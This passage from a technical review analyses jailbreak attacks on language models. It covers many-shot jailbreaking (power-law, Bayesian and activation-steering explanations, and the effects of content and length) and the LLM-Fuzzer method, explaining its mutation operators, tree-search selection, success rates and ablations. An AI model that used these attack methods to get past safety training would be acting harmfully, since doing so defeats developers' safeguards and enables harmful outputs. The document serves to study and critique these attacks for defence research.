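In both versions the exponent is always 1 because it comes from the averaging. Changing the task or model size changes $f$, $\sigma^2$ or $\delta$, which shifts the curve's height, its floor or the point where it starts to fall. However, larger models in the Claude 2.0 family had larger fitted exponents. The double scaling law is closer to the toy model because it uses one exponent for all model sizes, but that exponent was also fitted to the data and did not have to equal 1.

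Some of the variation might come from the fitting. If the true curve is $10/n + 10$, it falls from 20 at one shot to about 10.2 at 64, and a straight line between those points on a log-log plot has a slope of only $-0.16$. But the curve would bend visibly, because half of the total fall happens by the second shot and 90% by the tenth. A floor can therefore make an exponent of 1 look much smaller over a short range, but it is a poor explanation for lines that stay straight over hundreds of shots.

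Relaxing the assumptions is more promising. If the demonstrations resemble one another, or if the head attends to them unequally, the noise can shrink more slowly than $1/n$. Researchers would then need to explain why this happens more in some models than in others. Anil and colleagues left testing both mechanisms to future work. They showed that simple averaging is enough to produce *a* power law, so the observed curves don't require anything peculiar to jailbreaks.

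### Demonstrations as evidence

Internet text comes from many kinds of writers, and predicting the next word well depends on which kind wrote the text so far. On the Bayesian account, a language model behaves as if it assigned a probability to each possible source and updated these probabilities as it processed more text. Safety training makes a refusing assistant by far the most probable source at the start of a chat, but each harmful demonstration is evidence that the source is a compliant assistant.

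Bayes' theorem is simplest in terms of odds. Let $C$ be the compliant assistant, $R$ the refusing one, and $d_1, \dots, d_n$ the demonstrations. If the demonstrations are independent, then

$$\frac{P(C \mid d_1, \dots, d_n)}{P(R \mid d_1, \dots, d_n)} = \frac{P(C)}{P(R)} \times \prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{P(d_i \mid C)}{P(d_i \mid R)}$$

Suppose the odds start at one to a million against the compliant assistant, and each demonstration is twice as probable if the assistant is compliant. The odds then double with every shot:

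| Demonstrations | Odds, compliant to refusing | Probability of compliant |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 1 to 1,000,000 | 0.0001% |
| 10 | about 1 to 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 20 | about 1 to 1 | 51% |
| 30 | about 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% |

If further safety training made the attacker's starting odds a thousand times worse, the attacker would need only ten more demonstrations to offset it. Training that made each demonstration weaker evidence would be more effective. If each demonstration multiplied the odds by about 1.4 instead of 2, the number needed to reach even odds would double from 20 to 40.

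*Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (2023) generalises this point. It proves, within its own theoretical framework, that if a model has any probability above zero of showing a behaviour, some prompt can trigger that behaviour, and longer prompts can make it more probable. Training that makes a behaviour rare without eliminating it therefore leaves the model vulnerable to such prompts. As Anil and colleagues note, the proof assumes that the model carries out Bayesian inference over its prompt. It also shows only that a suitable prompt exists, and that prompt could be too long for the context window or too hard for an attacker to find.

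#### Testing the Bayesian account

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, turned the idea into a formula that they could fit to data. Write $P^+$ for the probability that the source behind the demonstrations gives to an answer of that kind, and $P^-$ for the probability under the alternative source. Their prior probabilities are $\rho^+$ and $\rho^-$. The expected probability of the next answer is

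$$p(n) = \frac{\rho^+ (P^+)^{\kappa n + 1} + \rho^- (P^-)^{\kappa n + 1}}{\rho^+ (P^+)^{\kappa n} + \rho^- (P^-)^{\kappa n}}$$

This is a weighted average of $P^+$ and $P^-$, and the weight moves towards $P^+$ as examples accumulate. The factor $\kappa$ measures how much the model learns from each example. Arora and colleagues added it because real examples span many tokens and differ in how informative they are.

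They first tried the Bayesian law on small networks they had trained on artificial text. Five random processes generated the text in equal proportions, so the fitted priors should have been equal, and they roughly were. When the team fitted each formula to the first 5% of a learning curve and predicted the rest, the Bayesian law had an average error of 4.9% of the mean value, against 6.2% for the power law and 11.4% for the bounded power law. All three did about equally well when fitted to whole curves.

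Next they fine-tuned the networks on text from just one of the five processes. After enough of this training, the prior for that process rose abruptly, though larger networks needed more training before it did. Learning from pairs of preferred and rejected texts also changed how well the networks predicted text from each process, and all the formulas fitted worse afterwards. So not every method of later training changes only the prior.

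The formulas were hard to tell apart on real models. Arora and colleagues tested seven Gemma and Llama models, ranging from 1 billion to 405 billion weights, on reasoning questions, personality questions and a many-shot jailbreaking dataset built from HarmBench. Average errors ranged from 16.0% to 16.8%, and most of the differences were not statistically significant. The power law is therefore one of several formulas that describe the curves well.

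The most relevant comparison is between two versions of Llama 3.1 8B, before and after training to follow instructions. According to the fitted formula, the training had lowered the prior for harmful behaviour, but with enough demonstrations the probability of the harmful source still rose close to its maximum. This matches the odds example, where a worse starting point delays the change but doesn't prevent it. Arora and colleagues call their results compatible with a Bayesian reading, but say they have not proved that models are Bayesian, since formulas with no such basis fitted as well.

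The simplest Bayesian model also predicts a curve of the wrong shape. In the odds example, the probability of the compliant assistant climbs from 3% at 15 shots to 97% at 25, and then the remaining probability halves with each additional shot. A power law has no such sudden change, and each further gain of the same proportion requires multiplying the number of shots by the same factor. Averaging over many questions could explain some of the difference, because a mixture of curves that fall at different rates can look like a power law over a limited range.

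### Drift inside the network

If a model does change its estimate of who is speaking, the change should be visible in its activations. Researchers studying refusal had already found a place to look. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues reported that a single direction in the activations controlled refusal in several chat models. Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, set out the standard way to find it. Run a set of harmful requests that the model refuses and a set of harmless ones, record the activation at a fixed position in layer $l$, and average each set. The refusal direction is the difference between the two averages:

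$$r^{(l)} = \mu^{(l)}_{\text{harmful}} - \mu^{(l)}_{\text{harmless}}$$

Adding a multiple of $r^{(l)}$ to the model's activations pushes it towards refusing, and subtracting one pushes it towards complying. This technique, called activation steering, is a research tool that customers of a commercial system could not use, because it requires access to the model's internals.

Chen and colleagues looked for a similar shift under many-shot prompts. They placed 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 harmful demonstrations before a fixed harmful question and recorded the activation at the last token. They plotted these activations in the two dimensions that best captured the variation among a separate set of harmful and harmless prompts. With one demonstration, the activations fell among those of the harmful prompts. They moved further away with each increase in the number of demonstrations, and at 16 they formed a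 separate cluster on the harmless side. The pattern was similar in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B.

The plots fit the idea of a gradual change, but crossing to the harmless side cannot fully explain why the attacks work, because the same Llama model still resisted most attacks at 32 shots in Ma and colleagues' tests. Yang and colleagues also cite 2025 work which found that models represent the harmfulness of a request separately from the decision to refuse it. Chen and colleagues built their axes from harmful and harmless prompts, so the drift could mean that the model represents the question as less harmful, that its tendency to refuse is weaker, or both.

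#### Is it fine-tuning in disguise?

Chen and colleagues interpret the drift as implicit fine-tuning. Let $Z(x;\theta)$ be the activation for question $x$ in a model with weights $\theta$, and let $\mathcal{L}_i$ be the loss on demonstration $i$, which is low when the model gives the harmful answer a high probability. One small step of real fine-tuning on the $n$ demonstrations would change the activation by approximately

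$$\Delta Z(x) \approx -\eta\, J(x)\,\frac{g_1 + g_2 + \dots + g_n}{n}$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size. The gradient $g_i$ of $\mathcal{L}_i$ describes how small changes in the weights would alter that loss, and the matrix $J(x)$ describes how the same changes would alter the activation. Chen and colleagues argue that reading the demonstrations moves the activation in this same direction. They draw on earlier mathematical work that rewrites the effect of a prompt on one block of a network as a small change to that block's weights.

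They describe this as a proof, but the derivation is weaker because it defines the new activation as the one a fine-tuning step would produce and then expands that definition, without deriving the step from what the attention layers compute. Rewriting a prompt's effect as a change in weights doesn't supply that derivation, because one could do the same for any prompt, including meaningless text, and the change need not make harmful answers more likely.

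The formula also fails to predict the main observation, that the drift grows with the number of shots. Because it divides by $n$, sixteen similar demonstrations would move the activation about as far as one. The step size would have to grow with the number of shots, and the derivation gives no reason why it should. The comparison with fine-tuning is still a useful hypothesis, and it led Chen and colleagues to SafeEnd, a defence that adds a single example of a refusal. A direct test would fine-tune a copy of the model on the same demonstrations and check whether its activations move in the same direction as the prompted model's.

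#### One direction is not enough

Later studies suggest that refusal is more complicated than a single direction. In *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2025) used sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that break an activation into many features. They started from features close to the refusal direction and searched for sets whose removal made a model comply. With these sets removed, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 70% of 861 test prompts, and the smaller Gemma-2-2B to 33%.

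Many of the features in these sets were inactive on the prompts, but removing them still increased the number of harmful answers. Removing the full sets produced about 600 harmful answers on Llama and about 280 on Gemma, while removing only the active features produced 372 and 103. Some features probably act as backups that switch on only after others have been suppressed. A many-shot attack may therefore have to weaken several overlapping parts of the network to succeed, and a two-dimensional plot can't show whether it does.

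When a model reasons before it answers, that reasoning can also affect whether it refuses. Yang and colleagues steered DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B on 100 harmful requests that it normally refused. Under steering, the model complied with 39% of them when its original written reasoning was held fixed, 70% when the reasoning was removed, and 94% when it wrote new reasoning. When the team kept that new reasoning but switched the steering off, the model still complied with 48%.

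In this model, refusal depends partly on the activations and partly on what the model has written in its reasoning. If the same is true of larger reasoning models, demonstrations that shift the activations could still fail when the model writes out reasons for refusing. They could also be more effective than usual if the reasoning followed the demonstrations. Yang and colleagues tested one small model and no many-shot prompts, so both possibilities are untested.

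#### Linking drift to evidence

*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) connects the drift in activations with the Bayesian account. It treats examples in the prompt and steering of the activations as two ways of changing the same belief. In experiments on Llama-3.1-8B, the learning curve was an S-shaped function of $n^{1-\alpha}$. In terms of odds, this means

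$$\log \text{odds}(n) = b + c\,n^{1-\alpha}$$

with constants $b$ and $c$. The $\alpha$ here is not the exponent of the many-shot power law. Setting it to zero gives the simple Bayesian model, in which every example counts equally. With $\alpha = 0.5$, it takes four times as many examples to double the effect, so the transition is much more gradual.

Steering the activations shifted the whole curve, as expected if steering changes the model's belief. The formula predicted the results at steering strengths held out from the fitting, and the researchers ran the same tests on a Qwen and a Gemma model. This supports the combined account better than a good fit alone would. It also suggests that the explanations describe the same process, in which evidence from the demonstrations accumulates with diminishing returns and appears inside the network as drift in the activations.

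### How much depends on what the demonstrations contain

Kim and colleagues found that harmless examples and filler text can also weaken refusals. This is a problem for all three accounts so far, which assume that the model responds to the content of the demonstrations. In the simple Bayesian account, a polite answer about cooking is about as probable from a refusing assistant as from a compliant one, so it should barely change the odds that the assistant is compliant.

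Shah and colleagues provide a cleaner test, because their prompts combined a harmful request with long harmless text on a related subject and no harmful examples. They ran 80 HarmBench requests on four models and also tried the many-shot attack. These are the success rates, in per cent:

| Model | Request alone | With long harmless text | Many-shot attack |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23.7 | 58.8 | 45.0 |
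| Qwen2.5-7B | 23.7 | 42.5 | 22.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 58 | 54.5 | 12.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 23 | 28.8 | 50.0 |

The harmless text clearly made Llama and Qwen easier to jailbreak. On Gemini, the attack succeeded on about five more requests out of 80, which could be chance. Mistral refused less often as the text grew longer, but the attack's success rate fell slightly, apparently because the model became worse at carrying out the request. Longer prompts can therefore reduce refusals without increasing harmful answers.

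No single explanation covers the many-shot attack's results on all four models. On Gemini, harmful demonstrations doubled the success rate while harmless text had little effect, so content mattered a great deal. On Qwen the demonstrations made no difference, and on Mistral they made the attack succeed far less often than the plain request.

The effect of the request's position supports the same conclusion as the Gemini result. In Shah and colleagues' tests on Llama and Qwen, harmless text helped the attack much less when the request came at the end of the prompt. One of their explanations is that safety training mostly shows refusals directly after requests, so a long gap between the two is unfamiliar. A many-shot prompt avoids this gap by putting its target question last, where length alone should weaken refusal least. The attack can still work, so the demonstrations must be adding something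 on those models.

Harmless text had a much weaker effect on Llama-3.1-8B when Shah and colleagues replaced the related text with irrelevant material. They suspect that related text draws the model's attention away from the request, and that the model largely ignores irrelevant text.

Kim and colleagues argue instead that length is the main factor. Besides the results with harmless and meaningless material, they found that repeating a single example many times worked better on Llama models than using a varied set of harmful ones. Copies of an example add little new information, so this result is hard to explain if the model learns from the examples' content. But some of their data show that length isn't the only factor. When they replaced the questions and answers with continuous prose, the first weak point on most models moved from about a thousand tokens or fewer to several thousand.

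The proposed mechanism is that the model picks up a general tendency to respond, whatever the content. That would explain why harmless questions and answers work, since the assistant answers every question in them. It doesn't explain why meaningless prose works, since that contains no assistant. The opening instruction that encouraged compliance also remains a confounding factor. With a safe instruction, the early weak point largely disappeared, leaving mainly a rise in successful attacks near the maximum context length.

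That remaining rise is the best evidence in the study for an effect of length alone. Arora and colleagues found that many models performed worse near the end of their context windows, so they discarded the last 10% when fitting their curves. Very long prompts probably degrade several abilities at once, including refusal. At shorter lengths, the results fit better with a mixture of effects, in which the demonstrations teach the model something and the length makes it less able to refuse. The mixture clearly differs between models, and almost all of this evidence comes from small open models released in 2024, so it is a weak guide to the large systems of 2026.

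### Can the attack be removed without harming in-context learning?

In-context learning is one of the main reasons to want a long context window. A company can show a model 200 examples of correctly sorted customer complaints and have it sort the next one, with no training. If the many-shot attack uses the same ability, removing one might damage the other. Spelled out, the argument runs as follows:

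1. Harmless in-context learning and many-shot jailbreaking both follow power laws.
2. The best explanation is that the same circuits, meaning the same working parts of the network, produce both.
3. Any change that stops those circuits from learning harmful behaviour will also weaken harmless in-context learning.
4. So nobody can remove the attack without making the model less useful.

Anil and colleagues were more cautious, writing that if the circuits are shared, it may be hard to protect a model without harming in-context learning. The full argument depends on every step, and there are counterarguments to each step after the first.

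A shared curve is weak evidence that harmless in-context learning and many-shot jailbreaking use the same circuit. In Anil and colleagues' toy model, two different mechanisms, averaging out noise and diluting the start token, lead to the same exponent. Arora and colleagues found that several formulas fit real learning curves about equally well, so the curves do not establish that the relationship is a power law. Researchers could get better evidence by finding the attention heads that support harmless in-context learning, switching them off, and checking whether the many-shot attack also fails.

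Two other findings give some support to a shared circuit. Kim and colleagues found that only harmful examples swayed Llama-3.1-8B before its instruction training, as expected of a model that simply imitates its examples. The experiment with replaced tags shows that models quickly learn from the text itself who is speaking, which is useful in both harmless chats and attacks. The two processes probably have something in common, but they could share the parts that read the demonstrations and still differ in what happens next.

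A model might read harmful demonstrations correctly, work out what pattern they follow, and still refuse because the target question is harmful. People can easily understand what a list of examples has in common without adding to it. Research on refusal gives some reason to think that models could too, since they seem to represent harmfulness separately from the decision to refuse. A developer could also screen prompts with a separate filter, without changing the model itself.

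In one training experiment, Anthropic fine-tuned a model to give harmless answers after up to ten demonstrations, covering every combination of harmful and harmless questions and answers, and then tested it with up to 30. Contrary to what a defender would want, harmless examples no longer made harmless answers more likely, while harmful examples still made harmful answers more likely at the same rate as before.

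Anil and colleagues attribute the flat curve for harmless examples to the model's training, which had already taught it what harmless answers look like, so further examples added nothing. This is a simpler explanation than damage to in-context learning, though such damage would support the argument. Testing for it would require tasks that the training had not covered.

Results on commercial models also count against the strong conclusion. In Chen and colleagues' tests, only about 10% of many-shot attacks succeeded against GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and both models can still learn from examples. A product can therefore remain useful even when the attack's success rate is greatly reduced. The developers may have used filters outside the model, so the results don't show that anyone has separated the circuits.

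Incomplete removal of harmful behaviour is still a concern. If the Bayesian account is roughly right, any harmful behaviour to which a model still assigns some probability can return after enough demonstrations, and a longer context window has room for more of them. Some legitimate tasks also require harmful text in the prompt. A moderation team might supply hundreds of abusive messages as examples so that a model can recognise the next one, and a defence that made the model ignore them would make it worse at that job.

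## Fuzzing a language model: seeds, selection and mutation

A many-shot prompt follows a fixed pattern, so an attacker can write one without first learning anything about the target model. Fuzzing can only find working prompts by trial and error. The method comes from software testing, and researchers had to replace several parts of it before they could use it on language models.

### How software fuzzing works

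In the late 1980s, a researcher at the University of Wisconsin was working from home over a telephone line during a storm. Noise on the line added stray characters to the commands, and these characters crashed some basic UNIX programs. In *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities*, Miller, Fredriksen and So (1989) tested for such crashes deliberately. They wrote a program called fuzz that produced up to 100,000 random characters at a time, and fed its output to 88 utilities, including text editors, compilers and mail programs. Between 24.5% and 33.3% of the utilities crashed or hung, depending on the version of UNIX.

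UW-Madison's project website, *Fuzz Testing of Application Reliability*, lists three features of classic fuzz testing. First, the input is random and requires no knowledge of the program. Second, a program fails only if it crashes or hangs, so it can respond with nonsense and still pass. Third, the testing is almost entirely automatic, which the first two features make possible.

Random characters rarely get far into a program that expects a particular file format. American Fuzzy Lop (AFL), a widely used fuzzer from 2013, therefore starts with ordinary input files and learns from the program's reactions. American Fuzzy Lop's *The afl-fuzz approach* describes its main loop, which in simplified form is:

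1. Put the starting files in a queue.
2. Take the next file and trim it as far as possible without changing how the program behaves.
3. Make many altered copies, for example by flipping single bits or joining parts of two files.
4. Run the program on each copy and record its route through the code.
5. Add a copy to the queue if its route includes a step that no earlier run took.

AFL records the route by inserting a few extra instructions at each branch in the program. Suppose earlier runs went through blocks of code in the order A, B, C, D, E, and a new input produces A, B, C, A, E. The steps from C to A and from A to E are new, so AFL keeps the input even though nothing has crashed. Later mutations can start from that input and reach further into the program.

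This feedback makes a large difference. *Technical Details*, a document from AFL's successor project, AFL++, reports a test on the program GNU patch, starting from a dummy text file. The starting file reached 156 blocks of code. Blind mutation reached 228, while AFL's full method reached 1,765 in a comparable number of runs.

### What a language model lacks

*GPTFUZZER* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) adapted AFL's loop for jailbreak prompts. Since a harmful answer doesn't crash a language model, it used a judge to tell compliance from refusal. Yu and colleagues published a revised version with new experiments in 2024 as LLM-Fuzzer.

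A language model also has no useful equivalent of code coverage. An ordinary program takes different branches for different inputs, but a language model performs much the same calculations for every prompt. A researcher with access to the weights could record activations instead, but a black-box tester sees only the response.

The judge's verdict is therefore used both to report failures and to guide the search, and it guides the search poorly. AFL keeps inputs that make progress without causing a crash, whereas LLM-Fuzzer keeps a prompt only if it has already produced a harmful answer. Yu and colleagues' classification of responses includes cases where the model plays the role that a prompt suggests but withholds the harmful content. Such a response might be a step towards a jailbreak, but the fuzzer gives it the same score as a flat refusal.

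AFL's mutations are also a problem for text. Flipping one bit in the code for the letter "e" turns "heat" into "hdat". A reader can cope with one such change, but a few dozen make a paragraph unreadable. Yu and colleagues argue that prompts damaged this way are unlikely to work, so they use a language model to rewrite prompts instead. The argument is plausible, though they didn't test random character changes. Gradient-based attacks do produce unreadable strings that jailbreak models, but they find those strings through a search that uses the model's weights.

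### Is it still fuzzing?

Manès, Han and colleagues (2018), in *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing*, define fuzzing as running a program on inputs from a space that extends beyond those the program expects. The inputs don't have to be chosen at random. Fuzz testing uses fuzzing to test whether a program violates a security policy, as determined by a "bug oracle". *Program State Abstraction for Feedback-Driven Fuzz Testing using Likely Invariants* (2020) widens the definition from programs to any system under test. LLM-Fuzzer fits these definitions if the developer's ban on harmful output counts as the policy and the judge as the oracle.

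The term "fuzzing" fits less closely on two points. A chat model accepts any text, so "unexpected" input can only mean text that its safety training did not prepare it for, and nobody can draw that boundary exactly. LLM-Fuzzer also lacks two of the three features of classic fuzzing, because it starts from attacks that people designed and relies on a judgement about meaning, which can be wrong, rather than on an observable crash. But researchers have always used the word loosely. When Manès and colleagues were unsure whether a publication belonged in their survey, they included it if it contained the word "fuzz".

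The name "fuzzing" describes the procedure reasonably well, but it could make the search sound more thorough than it is. Prompt fuzzers have no equivalent to the way a coverage-guided fuzzer can measure how much of a program's code it has reached, so a run that finds no jailbreaks is weak evidence that none exist.

Several other automated attacks also try many prompts, and they differ in how they use the results:

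| Method | How it makes the next prompt | What guides it | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling | Sends the same prompt again, or an independent variation | Nothing | Any success |
| Gradient search | Swaps individual tokens | Gradients, which require the weights | The best string so far |
| Genetic search | Mutates and combines members of a population | A score for each member | The highest-scoring members, which replace the others |
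| Fuzzing | Mutates a seed from a pool | Coverage or the judge's verdict | Every input that succeeds or does something new |

Fuzzing and genetic search overlap the most. American Fuzzy Lop describes its method as an "instrumentation-guided genetic algorithm". According to AFL++, this method differs from greedier genetic methods because it adds new finds to the queue without automatically replacing the old ones, so the fuzzer can follow several unrelated leads at once. In its tests, repeatedly improving a single input was not much better than blind mutation.

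### LLM-Fuzzer step by step

LLM-Fuzzer's seeds are 77 jailbreak templates that people had shared online. Each one describes a scenario and has a slot for a question. Yu and colleagues excluded templates that needed rewriting by hand for every question. They also turned templates that relied on several messages into single messages, so each attempt takes one query.

The loop then runs as follows:

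1. Select a template from the pool.
2. Choose one of five mutation operators at random, and have a language model apply it to the template.
3. Insert a harmful question into the new template and send the result to the target model.
4. Have the judge, a small language model trained on hand-labelled responses, mark the answer as harmful or harmless.
5. Add the new template to the pool if it worked, or discard it if it did not.
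6. Repeat until the queries run out or the tester has what they need.

Two of the operators mainly add variety. *Generate* produces a template in a similar style with different content, and *crossover* blends two templates into one. The other three revise a single template. *Expand* adds context at the beginning, *shorten* condenses the text, and *rephrase* changes the wording but keeps the meaning. Yu and colleagues used GPT-3.5 Turbo with random sampling for the rewriting, so the same operator can turn one seed into many different templates.

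The fuzzer has two modes. In the single-question mode, it looks for any template that gets an answer to one particular question, and stops when it finds one. In the multi-question mode, it tries each new template on 100 questions and uses the share of harmful answers as the reward, so a template that works on 90 of them gets 0.9. This gives the search much more information, but each template requires 100 queries.

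### Choosing which template to mutate

A fuzzer has to divide its queries between templates that have done well and templates it has hardly tried. If it concentrates on early successes, it may miss better templates, but if it treats all templates alike, it wastes queries on poor ones. LLM-Fuzzer selects templates with MCTS-Explore, a variant of Monte Carlo tree search, which also has to balance promising options against untested ones.

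The rule arranges the templates in a tree. The 77 seeds sit directly below the root, and each successful mutation becomes a child of the template it came from. Every template has a score, which researchers call UCT (upper confidence bounds applied to trees):

$$\text{UCT} = \frac{r}{n} + \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln N}{n}}$$

Here $r$ is the total reward that has come through this template, $n$ is the number of times the search has visited it, and $N$ is the number of visits to its parent. The first term is the average reward, and the second is an uncertainty bonus that shrinks as the search visits the template more and grows slowly as it visits the template's siblings.

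Take an invented case in which the parent has 20 visits. One seed has earned a total reward of 3 over 10 visits, and another has earned 0.2 on its only visit:

$$\frac{3}{10} + \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln 20}{10}} \approx 1.07, \qquad \frac{0.2}{1} + \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln 20}{1}} \approx 2.65$$

The search picks the second seed, even though its average reward is lower, because one visit is weak evidence of how good the seed is. If the next mutations of that seed fail, its score falls and the search returns to the first seed.

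#### Stopping early

The search starts at the root and moves to the highest-scoring child at each level. Ordinary tree search continues until it reaches a leaf, a template with no children, so a template that has produced one successful child is never mutated again, however promising it is.

MCTS-Explore fixes this by stopping the search with probability $p = 0.1$ after each step down the tree. In a branch with five templates in a line, the search must continue past the first four to reach the last, which happens with probability $0.9^4$, or about 66%. Otherwise, it mutates one of the earlier templates.

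#### Penalising depth

Without a further change, the search could keep refining one family of templates and neglect the rest. MCTS-Explore therefore reduces rewards in the deeper parts of the tree. If a new template has reward $R > 0$, the adjusted reward is

$$R' = \max(R - \alpha L,\; \beta)$$

with $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0.2$. The path length $L$ counts the root and every template down to the one selected for mutation. The fuzzer adds $R'$ to the total for each of them, so a successful template also improves the scores of its ancestors. A reward of 0.9 becomes 0.6 at path length 3. At length 8, subtraction alone would leave 0.1, so the floor raises it to 0.2.

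The floor ensures that every success gets some reward, but it also gives the same reward to templates with very different success rates. When the fuzzer mutates an original seed, $L$ is 2, and every success rate from 1% to 40% gets an adjusted reward of 0.2. From length 8 onwards, a template that works on all 100 questions gets the same reward as one that works on a single question.

This loss of detail may not matter much. Yu and colleagues report that performance stayed fairly stable when they varied $\alpha$ between 0.1 and 0.5. At $\alpha = 0.5$, the penalty is at least 1 even for the original seeds, so every success gets the floor value. If performance is stable even there, the fuzzer's results depend mostly on tracking whether a template works at all, and tracking how often it works adds little.

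#### How strongly does the rule favour good seeds?

In the multi-question mode, a budget of 50,000 queries allows only 500 new templates, or between six and seven for each original seed. With so few visits, the uncertainty bonus is large. If one seed had an average adjusted reward of 0.5 and the other 76 had zero, the published formula would give the good seed roughly 15 of the 500 visits and each of the others about six.

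This preference is mild, yet the paper's diagrams show ordinary tree search concentrating heavily on a few seeds. The 2023 version of the formula multiplied the bonus by an adjustable constant $c$, and a value well below 1 would produce this concentration. The published formula has no such constant, so a tester who follows it exactly may search the seeds more evenly than in the original experiments.

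In the single-question mode, the selection rule has almost no feedback to use, because every reward is zero until the first success, which ends the run. The pool therefore never grows, and the UCT score reduces to $\sqrt{2 \ln N / n}$, which is highest for the least-visited seed. As described, the fuzzer cycles through the 77 seeds and tries a new mutation of each, which is close to repeated sampling with a language model supplying the variations.

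### Results on models from 2023 and 2024

Yu and colleagues tested LLM-Fuzzer on a January 2024 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo and on Llama-2-7B-Chat, a small open model from 2023. For the single-question test, they allowed up to 500 queries for each of 100 questions. For the multi-question test, they used 50,000 queries per model. These are the averages over five runs:

| Measure | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2-7B |
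|---|---:|---:|
| Questions answered, of 100 | 96.85 | 90.00 |
| Average queries per question | 225 | 345 |
| Success rate of the best template | 89.2% | 57.8% |
| Success rate of the five best together | 93.1% | 85.0% |

Producing a successful template for GPT-3.5 Turbo took about 64,000 tokens on average and cost roughly five US cents. These figures show that automated rewriting could cheaply revive old jailbreaks at the time. Developers have since replaced both target models, so the figures cannot be used to estimate how well the attack would work on a model from 2026.

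The last row of the table is the ensemble attack success rate. It is the share of questions for which at least one template in a set works. For a set of templates $T$ and questions $q_1, \dots, q_N$,

$$\text{EASR}(T) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\text{some } t \in T \text{ gets a harmful answer to } q_i\big]$$

The ensemble's success rate depends on how much the templates' successes overlap, as well as on how often each template works. Suppose five templates each work on half the questions. The ensemble rate is 50% if they all work on the same half, but about 97% ($1 - 0.5^5$) if their successes are independent. The ensemble also gets five attempts at every question, so its rate isn't comparable with that of an attack that gets one.

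#### The starting point of zero

The paper compares these results with a 0% success rate for the original 77 templates. That rate doesn't measure how good the templates were, because the team chose the 100 questions so that none of the templates worked on either model.

The 2023 experiments give a better idea of the improvement because they were not limited to questions on which every seed had failed. On ChatGPT, the best human-written template already worked on 99% of questions, which left almost no room to improve. On Llama-2-7B, the best template worked on 20%, and fuzzing raised that to 60%. Testing on hard questions does show that the fuzzer can succeed where every seed has failed. It doesn't show how much of that success comes from the search, because the team did not compare the fuzzer with resending the original templates several hundred times. If the target model samples its answers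 at random, some of those attempts might succeed too.

The single-question results are somewhat uncertain because the judge makes mistakes. In a validation test, it wrongly marked 2.7% of harmless responses as harmful, or about one in 37. The fuzzer needed an average of 225 queries to get a success on GPT-3.5 Turbo, so the judge must have been more accurate on these responses, or the runs would have ended much sooner. But a single false alarm ends a run and counts as a success, so some of the 97 successes may not be real.

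#### Do the templates work on other models?

To find templates that work more widely, Yu and colleagues ran the fuzzer on GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama-2-7B and Vicuna-7B together. The fuzzer rewarded a new template only if it worked on all three. The team then tried the best templates on 100 new questions and 12 other models, without further search.

Together, the five best templates succeeded on more than 80% of questions on several of these models, including Llama-2-70B, an early Claude model and Google's PaLM 2. The single best template exceeded 40% on eight models. These results are stronger evidence than those on the original 100 questions, because the team had used those same questions both to guide the search and to pick the best of about 500 templates. Some of those templates may have ranked highly partly by luck.

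The templates did worst on Gemini 1.0, a recent commercial model at the time. Yu and colleagues suggest that Google had tested it more thoroughly against attacks, but they could not check this. The high success rates may therefore not hold for newer systems. The result is also weak evidence of what a fuzzer could do if it ran directly on Gemini, because the search never received feedback from that model.

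### What the ablation supports

An ablation removes or replaces one part of a system to see how much that part contributes. Yu and colleagues repeated the multi-question test on Llama-2-7B with different selection rules, and then with each mutation operator switched off in turn. These are the success rates, in per cent:

| Version | Best template | Five best together |
|---|---:|---:|
| Random selection | 34.3 | 55.5 |
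| Each seed in turn | 29.2 | 56.6 |
| UCB | 53.8 | 81.7 |
| Ordinary tree search | 50.2 | 78.4 |
| Without generate | 54.4 | 82.3 |
| Without crossover | 52.4 | 79.2 |
| Without expand | 51.4 | 80.0 |
| Without shorten | 55.3 | 83.0 |
| Without rephrase | 55.6 | 83.8 |
| Full method | 57.8 ± 3.0 | 85.0 ± 3.6 |

UCB (upper confidence bound) uses a similar score to UCT but applies it to the whole pool, with no tree. The ± figures are standard deviations over five runs, and the paper gives these deviations only for the full method.

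Using feedback to choose seeds clearly helped. Random selection is more than 23 points behind the full method, far too much for chance if its results varied by a similar amount. The benefit of MCTS-Explore over UCB is much less certain. If UCB's results also had a standard deviation of 3 points, the standard error of the difference between two five-run averages would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{3^2}{5} + \frac{3^2}{5}} \approx 1.9$$

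The 4-point gap is about twice that, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance with so few runs. The gap for the five best templates together is even further from significance. Ordinary tree search did slightly worse than UCB, so there is no sign that arranging templates in a tree helps by itself.

The 2023 version partly supports the ranking, with 55% for UCB and 60% for the full method, but it gives no spread for these figures either. Yu and colleagues concluded from the later results that their design was the best option. The evidence favors feedback over random choice but doesn't settle which feedback rule is best.

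Researchers who fuzz ordinary software have struggled with the same problem. Schloegel, Bars and colleagues (2024), in *SoK: Prudent Evaluation Practices for Fuzzing*, reviewed 150 papers and tried to reproduce claims from eight of them, but could not fully confirm the results. The guidelines they discuss recommend at least ten runs on each of at least ten programs and a statistical test against a sensible baseline. LLM-Fuzzer's ablation has five runs on one model and no statistical test. Fioraldi, Mantovani and colleagues point out in *Registered Report* that many of AFL's design choices had also remained untested, even though other researchers routinely built on AFL.

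The full method's average success rate of 57.82% can't come from five runs of 100 questions each, because that average would be a multiple of 0.2%. The team may have used additional runs or repeated some queries, but the paper doesn't explain this.

#### The mutation operators

Removing any one operator lowered the success rate by 2 to 6 points. The drops for rephrase and shorten are small enough to be chance, but those for crossover and expand probably are not. In 2023, Yu and colleagues had instead tested one operator at a time. The best template produced by crossover alone had a success rate of 47%, compared with 23% for shorten alone and 60% for all five operators together.

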